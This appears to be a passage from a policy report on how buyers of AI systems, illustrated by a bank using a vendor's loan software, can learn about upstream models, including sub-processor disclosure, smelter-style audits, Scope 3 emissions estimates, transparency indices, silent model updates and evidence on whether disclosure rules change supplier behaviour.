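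Data protection law has the best-established version of a flow-down clause. Under Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a firm that handles personal data for a customer needs the customer's authorisation before it brings in another firm (a sub-processor). The firm must pass its own duties on to the sub-processor by contract, and it stays liable to the customer if the sub-processor breaks them. If the customer has given only a general authorisation, the firm must tell the customer about any change of sub-processor beforehand so that the customer can object.

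As a result, many software companies publish lists of their sub-processors and email customers when the lists change. The bank's recruitment vendor would say only that it used a leading language model. If the vendor sends applicants' CVs to an outside model maker, it must normally disclose that firm as a sub-processor, so the bank could find the name in a document it already has a right to see. The bank would not learn the name this way if the vendor runs a downloaded model on its own servers, and in neither case would it learn which version of the model the vendor uses.

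The evidence on compliance is mixed. In 2022 data protection authorities across Europe examined how about 100 public bodies used cloud services, and found that many struggled to negotiate with the big cloud companies and had too little knowledge of, or control over, the sub-processors behind them. The right to object is often of little use when the only practical remedy is to cancel the contract. The clause reliably produces names and notices, but a customer's power to act on them still depends on the customer's size.

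### Are model makers the smelters of AI?

In all these cases firms found it much easier to learn who their suppliers were than what those suppliers had done. The banks' registers and the sub-processor lists consist mainly of names, which contracts already contain. An AI duty would also cover test results and failures, and firms struggled to get that kind of information under the minerals law. HTI-1 obtained such facts from the seller, but only for the products the seller chose to supply.

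Smelter audits are the most promising precedent for getting facts from further up the supply chain. Like smelters, model makers combine material from an enormous number of sources, and afterwards nobody can reliably trace a given output to its origin. Both also keep their sources secret, and most buyers reach them through other firms. Baik and colleagues matched companies' reports to 301 smelters, whereas perhaps a dozen companies make the leading general-purpose models. One thorough audit of each model maker would cost far less than thousands of banks and vendors sending questionnaires.

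Thomas, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance*, also think that methods from other industries, including third-party certification, can be adapted to AI supply chains. They are mainly concerned with harm done while making AI, such as exploitative mining and data labelling. Smelter audits check for problems more like these than like a model's error rate. Thomas, Roberts and colleagues also consider industry-led schemes insufficient without other measures.

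The comparison is limited because a model's safety depends on how the buyer uses it, while the origin of a mineral is the same for every buyer. One audit can establish whether tin funded a militia for both a phone maker and a cannery. But a model's misreading of Greek payslips matters to a bank that uses it for loans and hardly at all to an advertising agency. A shared audit could cover a model's general tests, the maker's incident record and security, and whether the maker warns customers before changing versions. The vendor of the loan software would still have to test it on payslips.

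A model maker can also replace the model behind a product overnight, whereas a smelter can't alter metal it has already sold. Each certificate would therefore have to name a model version and expire when that version is replaced. Apart from that, RMI's public list would be a good template.

Buyers' power differs as well. Gabos observes that manufacturers' combined influence reaches the smelters and fades beyond them, partly because a manufacturer can do without any single smelter. One company told GAO that it had removed every smelter that failed to meet RMI's standards. A bank can't drop model makers that way when only a few are good enough for the job. Smelters could also leave the scheme, since American law never bound them. The makers of general-purpose models already have legal duties in the EU, so a legislature there could make the audit compulsory, which would matter more than pressure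 from banks.

Supervisors could use DORA's registers to direct such audits. These registers already cover the suppliers behind a bank's critical services, and supervisors combine them every year. Adding fields for the AI model and its version would take banks some work, and some would fill them in badly, but reasonably complete answers would be enough for supervisors to identify the five or six models most of the sector relies on and audit those first.

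## What AI buyers can learn from their suppliers today

Companies that report Scope 3 emissions already have a reason to ask their AI suppliers for emissions data, because purchased AI falls under Category 1. Suppliers provide very little of it, even though energy use is less awkward to disclose than safety failures.

### Counting the emissions from bought AI

Amazon, Google and Microsoft each offer cloud customers a tool that shows the emissions from the services they use. According to Llopis-Garcia, none of these tools broke the figures down by AI model as of October 2026. Google and Mistral have published the footprint of a typical prompt or response, but a customer can't apply those numbers to another model or region. Suppliers have not published energy figures per token, which would fill the gap.

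Llopis-Garcia sorts the data a buyer might have into four tiers. The buyer picks a tier for each AI service, so it may use several.

| Tier | What the buyer has | Typical product | How the buyer gets a figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (best) | The supplier's own emissions figure for this customer | None yet | Uses the supplier's figure |
| 2a | Exact token counts for each model | Direct access to a model, with a bill for each token | Multiplies tokens by a factor for the model and region |
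| 2b | The number of messages or users | An office assistant with a fee per user | Estimates the tokens, then does the same |
| 1 (worst) | The amount spent | Other software with AI inside it | Multiplies spending by an industry average |

The top tier is empty because no major AI provider offers customers independently checked figures for their own usage. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* has a similar top tier with the same problem. The energy figures that providers do publish tend to be averages for a typical prompt across all their customers.

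The bank's loan software belongs in Tier 1. The vendor holds the account through which the software reaches the model, so the vendor can see how many tokens are used, but the bank's bill shows only a price. Suppose the software handles 120,000 applications a year and uses 10,000 tokens on each, or 1.2 billion in total. Llopis-Garcia's emissions factor for a mid-sized model is 0.039 kg per million tokens on an average electricity grid, which gives about 47 kg a year, roughly what a petrol car emits on a 300 km drive. The vendor could move the software from the worst tier to the second best by sending the bank the token total.

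The 47 kg figure is a rough estimate. A less efficient set of servers would raise the factor 2.8-fold, and footprints vary twelvefold between classes of model and ninefold between regions. Buyers may not know which model they are using, even with well-known products. Microsoft's usage reports for its 365 Copilot assistant, for example, list prompts and active days but no model. In such cases, Llopis-Garcia's rule is to assume the class that uses the most energy, flag the service and disclose how much of the total rests on that assumption. The rule works like the cautious assumption in the bank's imagined safety report, because a supplier that identifies its model can only lower its customer's figure.

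Buyers who look for public data instead mostly find none. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) examined the 20 most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. In May 2025, 84% of the tokens went through models whose makers had released nothing that would let an outsider estimate the models' environmental impact, and 2% went through a model with directly reported figures. These figures cover one platform in one month, and the market has changed since, but Llopis-Garcia's findings from this autumn suggest that buyers are not much better off.

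Bad estimates spread easily in these conditions. Luccioni and colleagues read 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use and found that 53 repeated a claim that each request takes about 3 watt-hours, or ten times as much as a Google search. They traced the claim to a remark by the chairman of Google's parent company, who had no connection with OpenAI, and a figure for searches from a 2009 blog post. More careful outside estimates can also be badly wrong. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* cites research that found test-bench measurements overstate the energy models use in service by 4 to 20 times, because they miss the savings from running at scale.

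### Estimating safety from outside

Llopis-Garcia can estimate a closed model's energy use by assuming that it uses about as much as openly available models of similar size, which researchers have measured on similar hardware. This method doesn't work for safety, because two models of the same size might misread Greek payslips at very different rates.

But buyers can check safety more directly than carbon. Although they can't meter the energy a model uses in someone else's data centre, they receive its answers and can test them. The vendor could run 1,000 Greek payslips through the model and count the mistakes, which would directly measure its performance on the relevant task.

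The bank can answer only some of its six questions by testing the model. It can get test results, probe the safeguards and perhaps find failures. But testing can't reveal that the model invented income figures for another lender, or that the model maker plans to replace the model in June. A buyer with limited influence should probably use it to get information about incidents and version changes, which the buyer can't investigate itself, and do its own testing for the rest.

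### How well financial firms understand the AI they buy

The newest survey evidence comes from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat customers. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full survey.

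In a survey of UK financial firms, only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they had bought, against 77% for systems they had built, and 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Firms rated their own knowledge, and a firm that doesn't know what its vendor has left out may rate itself too highly. The survey's 2024 edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), asked a broader question, and 46% of firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used.

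Bought systems are also becoming more important relative to in-house ones. Of every 1,000 systems that firms reported in 2026, about 390 came from third parties. Firms rated about 70 of the 1,000 as highly material, including 37 from third parties. So nearly 10% of bought systems were highly material, compared with about 5% of in-house ones. The same calculation for 2024 gives 17% and 16%. The regulators caution against comparing the results directly with earlier years because the respondents and questions changed, and ten firms accounted for 43% of all the systems in 2026. Even so, firms now seem to know least about the group of systems where mistakes are more likely to matter.

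These firms already have trouble checking what they buy. When asked about governance difficulties, 54% cited applying model risk management to vendors' models, and 49% cited overseeing systems that third parties provide or strongly influence. Model risk management is a bank's routine for testing a model independently before and during use, and it depends on testers being able to find out how the model works.

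Another of the survey's findings gives less support to compulsory disclosure. Only 34% of respondents called limited transparency a major constraint on adopting third-party AI, compared with 40% who named security and resilience. Most firms apparently buy without knowing much and don't see this as a serious obstacle. Firms are also partly responsible for their own ignorance. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms that completed the full survey had a company-wide AI policy, but only about half monitored their systems continuously, and a similar share reviewed them periodically. Better supplier documents would do little for a firm that doesn't monitor what its software does.

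Firms expect the problem to grow, with 40% rating their dependence on critical third parties as a high or severe concern today and 63% doing so for the next one to three years. The Treasury has put the British cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under direct oversight by financial regulators, who were due to begin in July 2026. None of the four is mainly a model-maker, and neither is any company on the EU's list of critical suppliers. The oversight concerns resilience, so it wouldn't cover wrong answers about payslips.

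### Questionnaires for AI suppliers

Large buyers usually send vendors a standard questionnaire, and industry bodies have adapted these questionnaires for AI. The Cloud Security Alliance, which sets security standards for cloud services, published an AI version of its questionnaire in 2025. The questions follow a list of 243 controls (measures a firm should have in place) in 18 areas. The list separates the responsibilities of the cloud host, the model provider, the firm that builds the application and the customer. Vendors answer yes, no or not applicable, add an explanation, and can post their answers in a public registry.

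Many banks use the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire, which covers AI among other subjects and comes from Shared Assessments, a membership body for managing supplier risk. In 2024 FS-ISAC, through which financial firms share information about security threats, published a tool for assessing vendors of generative AI. Banks using it assess their own planned use of the product as well as question the vendor. That is sensible, because a bank can learn little from a vendor's answer about accuracy until it has decided what the software will do.

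The questions about upstream models on such forms mainly cover procedure: whether the vendor keeps an inventory of its suppliers, whether it reviews them and who is responsible for which control. A vendor can truthfully say it tests its software for bias, whatever the tests found. The bank would learn that the loan vendor had checked the model maker's security, but probably not which version of the model the vendor uses or how often that version misreads an income.

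Long forms also burden small firms most. If a vendor with five employees spent ten minutes on each of the 243 controls, its first set of answers would take one person about 40 hours, a full working week. The registry helps because the vendor can write the answers once and refer every customer to them.

None of the three bodies appears to publish response rates, and nobody seems to have checked a sample of AI vendors' answers against the facts. The nearest evidence is the poor quality of suppliers' replies under the American conflict minerals law. AI vendors might give better answers, since a bank has fewer of them to chase. They might also give worse ones, since a vendor that admits to a weak control could lose the sale.

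### What model makers publish

If the vendor can't or won't answer, the bank can read what the model maker has published. Since 2023, researchers have scored developers' openness in an annual Foundation Model Transparency Index (a foundation model is roughly the same as a general-purpose AI model). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives 13 companies scores out of 100, using indicators that cover the resources that went into a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use.

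The average score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group that averaged 36. Meta's score fell by 29 points from 2024, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14.

Part of the fall comes from a change of method. The researchers rewrote many indicators and added some on data acquisition, usage data and monitoring. Every company submitted its own report in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, and companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher. Some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, one of the three top scorers, published the computing power, energy use and emissions of its training in 2024 but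 not in 2025.

For a buyer, which topics companies leave out matters more than how much they disclose on average. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how customers use their models and what effects the models have. A bank that wanted to know whether other lenders use the same model, and with what results, would find almost nothing.

Companies disclosed more about their evaluations, but often gave too little detail about their methods for anyone to repeat a test. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model that has already seen the questions will do better on a test than on a payslip it has never seen, so the bank should treat published scores as optimistic.

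The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. This may mean that corporate customers ask for more information, or that smaller firms use openness to win them. Their openness doesn't help a bank whose vendor built on a model from the middle group. The scores measure only public disclosure, so a company with a low score may tell large customers more in private.

### Updates that nobody announces

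Even an excellent document is of little use if it describes a different model from the one answering the bank's requests. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) studies whether outsiders can match documents to the models in use. It defines a silent update as a change in a system's behaviour that the provider doesn't disclose and link to a named version and date. The provider might cause one by retraining the model or by changing a safety filter, the system prompt or the rules that decide which model receives a request.

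One study scored nine companies that sell direct access to their models on 29 questions about matters such as versions, change logs, retirement and safety evaluations. The average score was 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8. One person scored the companies from public documents, and a co-author then audited the evidence. The study measures disclosure, so it can't show how often companies update their models without announcing it.

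| What the company does | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives its models dated or numbered versions | 9 |
| Publishes release notes or a change log | 8 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Explains how customers can stay on a fixed version | 5 |
| Flags changes that affect safety in its release notes | 2 |
| Names the exact version it evaluated | 1, in part |
| Lets an outsider confirm that the version in service is the one it evaluated | 0 |

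AI suppliers reliably announce launches and price changes, but are much less reliable about announcing changes to existing models. Their safety results can also be hard to match to a particular version. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for models it calls gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, while customers can choose versions with a date in the name. The report doesn't identify which dated version produced the results, so a vendor using one of those versions can't be sure that the safety figures apply to it.

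A vendor's model can also change without the vendor doing anything. Providers often offer a general name, or alias, that always points to their recommended version. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. If the loan vendor's software used an alias, the bank's March check would no longer cover the model in use once the provider updated it. The vendor can prevent this by choosing a fixed version where one exists, and whether it has done so may be the simplest useful question for the bank to ask.

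Buyers need to know which company hosts a model as well as its version, because the host can affect the model's answers and how long it stays available. Microsoft's cloud applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own service does not, so the same model can refuse a request on one and answer it on the other. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's cloud listed it for another 143 days. Some hosts compress a model to run it more cheaply, which can affect its answers. Of the seven hosts in the study, only Together AI disclosed the compression for each model.

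The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members of an advisory group discussing how little control British financial firms may have over vendors' updates, which often come at short notice. The members saw this as a possible source of correlated risk, since one update can reach many firms at once.

Providers could close much of the gap by identifying each model version with a code calculated from its contents, as the host Replicate does. A customer who records the code can later confirm that the version has not changed. A company that keeps its models secret could publish such a code without revealing anything else, though customers would still have to trust that the code belonged to the model they were using.

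Abraham and Bucknall also propose rules for when a provider must act:

- A marked change in a model's abilities or refusals, or a new dangerous ability, would require a fresh evaluation.
- A smaller measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documents.
- A change to a component such as the system prompt, a filter or the routing would require an entry in a log within a fixed time.

The log of components would be the most useful part for a bank, because it covers changes made without renaming the model. The thresholds for the other two rules are harder to set. Abraham and Bucknall accept that companies might keep their models' results steady on the reference tests while the models change in ways those tests don't measure.

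### What contracts promise

Most of the British firms rely partly on contracts. The standard business terms of large model makers usually include a promise not to train on customers' data without permission, and often some protection against copyright claims, but they usually exclude any guarantee that the answers are accurate. The bank's contract is normally with its vendor, which can't safely promise more about the model than its own supplier has promised.

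Some suppliers' terms limit what buyers can find out for themselves. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking, either directly or through a broader ban on using the service to compete. Cohere, which did very well on disclosure, is the clearest example, with terms that prohibit access "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, have the broader ban.

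These restrictions probably matter less to a bank than to a researcher. A bank that tests loan software on its own past applications isn't building a rival model. In the best-known case, Anthropic used such a clause in July 2025 to withdraw access from OpenAI, a competitor, and benchmarking was one of its concerns, according to press reports. The clauses are a greater obstacle for a laboratory that wants to test several models and publish the results for every lender. Abraham and Bucknall want a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing in research, audit or governance. Any law that relies on deployers to fill gaps with their own tests would need similar protection, and should extend it to commercial buyers.

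### Whether the US government gets better terms

The US federal government is about as large a customer as an AI company can have, so its terms indicate how much a buyer can get from its suppliers. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued instructions on buying AI, which apply to solicitations from that autumn. Under these instructions, agencies' contracts should bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, and should let agencies test and monitor a system for as long as they use it. Vendors should also give notice before adding new AI features or components.

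On paper, these terms are better than what most banks get. The notice term covers version changes, and the right to test avoids disputes over benchmarking clauses. But the terms bind only the vendor that signs the contract. If its software depends on another firm's model, the vendor can give notice only of the updates it hears about.

A second OMB memorandum, from December 2025, covers large language models in particular and gave agencies until March 2026 to change their purchasing policies. It implements an executive order against ideological bias in AI, so errors and misuse are not its main concern. As a minimum, agencies must obtain:

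- the acceptable use policy
- a model card or something equivalent
- guidance for users
- a way to report outputs that break the order's principles.

Most leading model makers already publish the first three, so the minimum would earn a 4, the grade for public material, on the scale in the bank's imagined report. Agencies can ask for more where they need it, including details of training, evaluations and any changes other firms have made to the model. The executive order directs agencies to avoid demanding model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and similarly sensitive technical data where possible.

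The government's buying power has been easier to see in prices than in disclosure. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their assistants for $1. There seems to be no public record of how often vendors have given notice of a change, or of what agencies learned from the extra documents. Agencies also buy much of their software through resellers, so, like the bank, they are a step or two away from the company that ran the tests.

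## Whether disclosure changes what suppliers do

Even if the bank overcame all these obstacles and published a complete report on the model behind its loan software, the model would misread just as many payslips as before unless somebody acted on the report. Buyers could bargain for improvements or go elsewhere. Investors, campaigners and journalists could put pressure on the bank or the model maker. A regulator could use the report to decide whom to investigate or what to charge.

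Research on carbon and human rights reporting gives some idea of how often disclosure changes what suppliers do. Most studies compare firms affected by a disclosure rule or request with similar unaffected firms, before and after it began. They are good at detecting that firms changed but weaker at showing why.

### When companies report on themselves

In 2013 the UK required listed companies to publish their Scope 1 and 2 emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared these companies' industrial sites with those of listed companies elsewhere in Europe over ten years, using verified emissions figures from the EU's carbon market. The companies covered by the rule cut emissions by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in gross margins. Each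 site's figures were already public, so the rule mainly made companies add them up and show shareholders the total.

Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, estimate that emissions fell by about 16% under the same rule, using less reliable data that included voluntary disclosures and outside estimates. Another version of the paper attributes the fall to pressure from investors, other stakeholders and competitors. The share prices of companies that disclosed high emissions for their industry also fell relative to the market.

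Some of those emissions may only have moved to foreign suppliers. Deng, Hung and Wang (2024), in *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains*, followed 843 companies, 321 of them under the UK rule, from 2008 to 2018. The UK companies' Scope 1 and 2 emissions fell, but their estimated emissions from purchases, which they didn't have to report, rose by 4.3%, so their total hardly changed. Because Scope 3 estimates are rough, Deng and colleagues also looked at the suppliers' own emissions. These rose at foreign suppliers and fell at British ones, which were also under the rule. Downar and colleagues had no data on sites outside Europe, so the two studies' findings are compatible.

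If an AI law covered only the systems a bank builds, the bank could escape it by buying its software. This is an argument for making companies report on their suppliers as well as themselves. Mahieux, Sapra and Zhang (2025) model the same problem mathematically in *Measuring Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, with outsourcing as a source of Scope 3 emissions and disclosure rules that differ between countries. In *Measuring Scope 3 Emissions*, Sapra concludes that regulators should design the Scope 1 and Scope 3 requirements together to limit this kind of outsourcing.

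American evidence shows that publication can matter. In 2010 the US Environmental Protection Agency began requiring more than 6,200 industrial sites to measure and report their emissions, but it published nothing until January 2012. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) compared these sites with Canadian ones, which had been disclosing their emissions since 2004, and found that the American sites cut emissions by 7.9% after publication. It found no significant change while only the agency saw the data, though that result depends on estimates of what the sites emitted before reporting began.

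The American cuts seem to have come from firms comparing themselves with competitors, rather than from pressure by customers or investors. Tomar found that sites cut more if they looked worse than their competitors in the published data, or if their owners habitually studied competitors' finances. Fear of legislation probably helped too, because the effect was larger in states whose senators favoured climate action. The firms did not simply move production abroad, and they increased capital spending, which suggests that they invested in cleaner equipment.

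A model maker might react similarly if it could see that a competitor's model made half as many mistakes on the same test. That would require published, comparable results, and most documentation under the EU AI Act is confidential. However, the AI Office can order a model maker to reduce a risk, while the American programme only collected data. Private reporting to a regulator may achieve more when the regulator has that power.

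### When investors report on the companies they finance

Since January 2016, French law has required insurers, pension funds and asset managers, but not banks, to report their exposure to climate risks and what they are doing about climate change. *Showing off cleaner hands* (Mésonnier and Nguyen, 2021) compared these investors with French banks and with financial institutions elsewhere in the euro area, using central bank records covering about 15,500 shares and bonds issued by fossil fuel companies. The investors' holdings of these securities fell by 39% relative to the comparison group, equivalent to about €28bn.

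These investors were reporting on companies they didn't control, so this rule is much closer to a Scope 3 duty than the British one. It seems to have had a large effect even though investors could choose their own methods and explain any omissions. But Mésonnier and Nguyen measured who held the securities, not what the oil and coal companies emitted, and any share these investors sold was bought by someone else. The investors also seem to have been more willing to give up companies outside the euro area, cutting those holdings 3.5 times as much as holdings inside it.

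Banks that made voluntary promises changed much less. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) uses European Central Bank loan records to study European members of the Net Zero Banking Alliance, who pledged to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050. These members didn't reduce lending to the industries they had promised to decarbonise, compared with banks that had made no pledge, and the results rule out a difference of more than 2.6%. Companies that borrowed from the pledging banks were no more likely to set climate targets, and their verified emissions didn't fall significantly, though the banks' environmental and social ratings improved.

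Compulsory reporting may appear to work better than voluntary promises partly because an investor can sell a bond in a morning, while a bank has loans that run for years and customers it wants to keep. A bank's relationship with its software vendor is more like a loan than a bond, so the French result probably overstates how quickly a reporting duty would make deployers change suppliers.

### When buyers ask suppliers or report on them

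A 2010 California law requires large retailers and manufacturers to disclose what they do to keep slavery and human trafficking out of their supply chains. Guoman She's 2022 study of the law, summarised on HKU Business School's page *Guoman She*, found that the companies checked their suppliers more and that the suppliers' human rights performance improved. The effects were stronger where campaign groups and socially conscious shareholders put more pressure on companies. HKU Business School's *Power to the Stakeholders* adds that companies improved without government pressure or the threat of a legal penalty.

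This is encouraging for a duty on deployers, because companies that only had to describe their own checks still affected their suppliers. But *Mandated Social Disclosure* found that investors in 105 retailers reacted badly when the law passed, particularly to its effect on larger firms and firms with riskier supply chains. The American conflict minerals law also seems to have affected suppliers, since many more smelters passed audits after it took effect, but whether it reduced violence is disputed.

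The carbon study closest to the bank's questionnaire concerns CDP, a British non-profit that sends suppliers one set of questions on behalf of many customers. *The Effect of Customer Demand for Carbon Disclosures Along Supply Chains* (Deng, 2025), a preliminary paper, compared suppliers whose customers joined the scheme between 2007 and 2019 with similar suppliers whose customers didn't. The larger of its two samples had 2,161 suppliers in the first group and 7,157 in the second. The suppliers that received requests cut their direct emissions by 6.9% to 8%. These figures cover direct emissions, so a supplier that outsourced its dirtiest work would also appear to have improved.

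The effect was stronger where more of a supplier's customers took part. This finding supports requiring every bank to ask the same questions. Participating customers also began using more supplier data in their own Scope 3 reports.

Publishing emissions figures may itself lead suppliers to cut emissions. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Corporate Disclosures for Green Supply Chains*, studied 6,401 yearly observations of suppliers between 2004 and 2019. Suppliers' emissions fell by 6.4% after a major customer began to publish Scope 3 figures, but not after a customer began to publish only Scope 1 or 2 figures. The study included only customers that kept the same supplier, so the fall doesn't come from replacing dirty suppliers with clean ones. But these customers chose to report, and companies that do so probably also press their suppliers in private. A legal duty would also cover many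 companies that don't care about their suppliers' emissions.

In other research, suppliers whose customers pressed them to cut emissions adopted targets, but their emissions, energy use and spending on new equipment and research didn't change. The share of suppliers under such pressure in the global sample, described by Oxford Law Blogs (2024), rose from a quarter in 2011 to over 80% in 2020.

*Deep and Shallow Decarbonization in Supply Chains* (Beck and Pedraza, 2026), a World Bank paper, may partly explain the disagreement. It compares about 11,100 suppliers that had at least one customer whose climate target an outside body had approved with about 13,300 that had no such customer. The first group's emissions per dollar of revenue fell by 8.8% relative to the second, though the average supplier's total emissions returned to their old level within two years. Suppliers whose customers had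 only announced that they would set a target made no meaningful cuts.

Even the verified targets affected suppliers unevenly. The half with the highest emissions per dollar cut them by about 19%. The cleaner half made no cuts and bought more carbon credits, which pay for reductions elsewhere. Suppliers whose customers had verified targets also tended to buy credits with lower quality ratings. An AI supplier that found better testing expensive might similarly send its customers another policy document or certificate instead.

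Some buyers respond to a reporting duty by buying less. In March 2021 the SEC began consulting on climate disclosure, and a year later it proposed requiring many listed companies, but not smaller ones, to report Scope 3 emissions. *Real Effects of Proposed Scope 3 Disclosures* (Carter, Lee and Yu, 2025) compares the two groups, 2,189 firms in all, using customs records from 2018 to 2023. The larger companies' imports fell, relative to sales, by 8.4% of a standard deviation (the usual spread between observations, so this is not an 8.4% fall in imports). They bought less from more polluting countries in particular, and their managers talked more about producing in-house. The SEC dropped Scope 3 from its final rule in 2024, so the prospect of the duty alone seems to have had this effect.

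Carter and colleagues can't tell whether total emissions fell, since a factory that loses an American customer may find another. Their most relevant finding for AI is that industries dependent on hard-to-replace imported minerals didn't reduce their imports, which suggests that companies need alternatives before they will change suppliers.

A disclosure duty can't change what suppliers do if companies ignore it. Since 2012, French companies with more than 500 employees have had to publish their direct and indirect emissions. *Mandatory Carbon Disclosure* (Bourveau, Garel and Romec, 2024) checked 2,124 private companies and found that only 53% had filed even one report between 2014 and 2021. Of those that filed, 47% included Scope 3, so only about a quarter of the companies reported on anyone but themselves and their energy suppliers. Companies in carbon-intensive industries were less likely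 to file. The law had no fine for failing to file until the end of 2015, when it introduced a €1,500 fine, and Bourveau and colleagues found no evidence of active enforcement.

A regulator can also make missing data expensive for buyers. The EU's border carbon charge makes importers pay for the emissions behind goods such as steel. En and Raney (2026) point out that a foreign supplier probably can't benefit from cleaner production unless it can also document it, so it has reason to do both. Requiring the bank to check applications by hand when test results are missing would work similarly. The vendor's product would then cost its customers more to use, which would give the vendor a stronger reason to reply than a poor grade in an annual report.

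### How much influence a bank has over a model maker

In Cho and colleagues' study, the suppliers that cut their emissions most were those with the least bargaining power and those most dependent on a major customer. The suppliers had named these customers in their annual reports, usually because they accounted for at least a tenth of sales.

The bank is not nearly that important to its model maker. Its loan software uses about 1.2 billion tokens a year. At an assumed price of €5 per million tokens, the model maker would earn €6,000 a year from it, paid by the vendor or the cloud firm. That would be 0.00006% of the model maker's revenue if it took in €10bn a year, and five thousand identical banks would provide 0.3%. The bank may spend much more on office assistants and coding tools, but even a €10m annual contract would be only 0.1%. A cloud firm that resells the model to thousands of customers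 has far more influence, but may not want to use that influence on behalf of loan applicants.

Threatening to leave is more realistic, but usually the vendor is the one that has to switch. It can often move its software to another company's model after retesting it. The fall in OpenAI's share of banks' AI uses suggests that banks as a group do change suppliers, though safety may not have been a reason. Moving between the leading companies might not give a buyer much more information, since most of them scored poorly in the 2025 transparency index. IBM scored far better, so a vendor that cared mainly about disclosure could switch to IBM if its models were good enough for the vendor's product.

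If they weren't, the leading models would be like the imported minerals in Carter and colleagues' study. A bank with enough engineers could instead run a downloadable model on its own servers, much as some American companies talked of bringing production in-house. The bank would then control when the model changed but have to do more of the safety testing itself.

Customers have won some concessions from AI suppliers, such as cover for their legal losses and promises not to train models on their data. These protect the customer but don't concern how suppliers test their models. A bank has less reason to press for tests that would protect loan applicants, because the applicants bear most of the harm from a wrong rejection. A duty to publish could increase the bank's interest in such tests a little, because it would be embarrassing to admit not knowing how a model was tested.

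The clearest change to a model maker's safeguards, the additions to Anthropic's Fable 5, came out of a security dispute, not a disclosure rule. Amazon, a downstream firm, had found the weakness, but the US government had the power to restrict the model. The case still suggests that banks' reports would be more likely to change what a model maker does if a regulator with powers over it read them than if the banks relied on their influence as customers.

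Investors would probably have less effect. As with the Californian retailers, they would react first to the firm that files the report, and selling a bank's shares puts little pressure on the maker of a model the bank uses. If many banks reported problems with a listed company's model, investors could press that company directly, but only if the reports named the model clearly enough for investors to connect them.

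### Safer use of an unchanged model

Supporters of a reporting duty can reply that people can benefit even if the model maker changes nothing. Suppose 3,000 of the bank's applications include a Greek payslip, and the model misreads the income on 11% of them, or 330. If the bank knows this, it can have staff read every Greek payslip. If they catch nine in ten of the mistakes, 33 remain.

This reply works better for AI than for carbon, because a bank can prevent much of the harm from a faulty model by using it carefully, while a carmaker's careful use of steel can't undo the emissions from making it. The French investors and the American importers also changed their own behaviour, whatever happened to the companies they left.

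A fair objection to publishing every test result is that the bank needs the information but doesn't need to publish it. The vendor could send the 11% figure in confidence, and might be franker if it knew the bank wouldn't publish it. But many buyers may not ask for the information unless something makes them, since most of the British financial firms surveyed this year didn't see limited transparency as a major constraint. The Californian companies checked their suppliers more once they had to describe their checks in public. A bank that had to publish a grade for its evidence, but not the evidence itself, would have a similar reason to ask.

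A reporting duty could also make the bank's choices worse. A vendor that reports misreading 11% of Greek payslips looks worse than one that has never tested its software on them, so the bank might switch to the untested vendor. Or it might stop using the software altogether, as some importers stopped using foreign suppliers, and give the payslips to loan officers, which would be safer only if the officers could read Greek.
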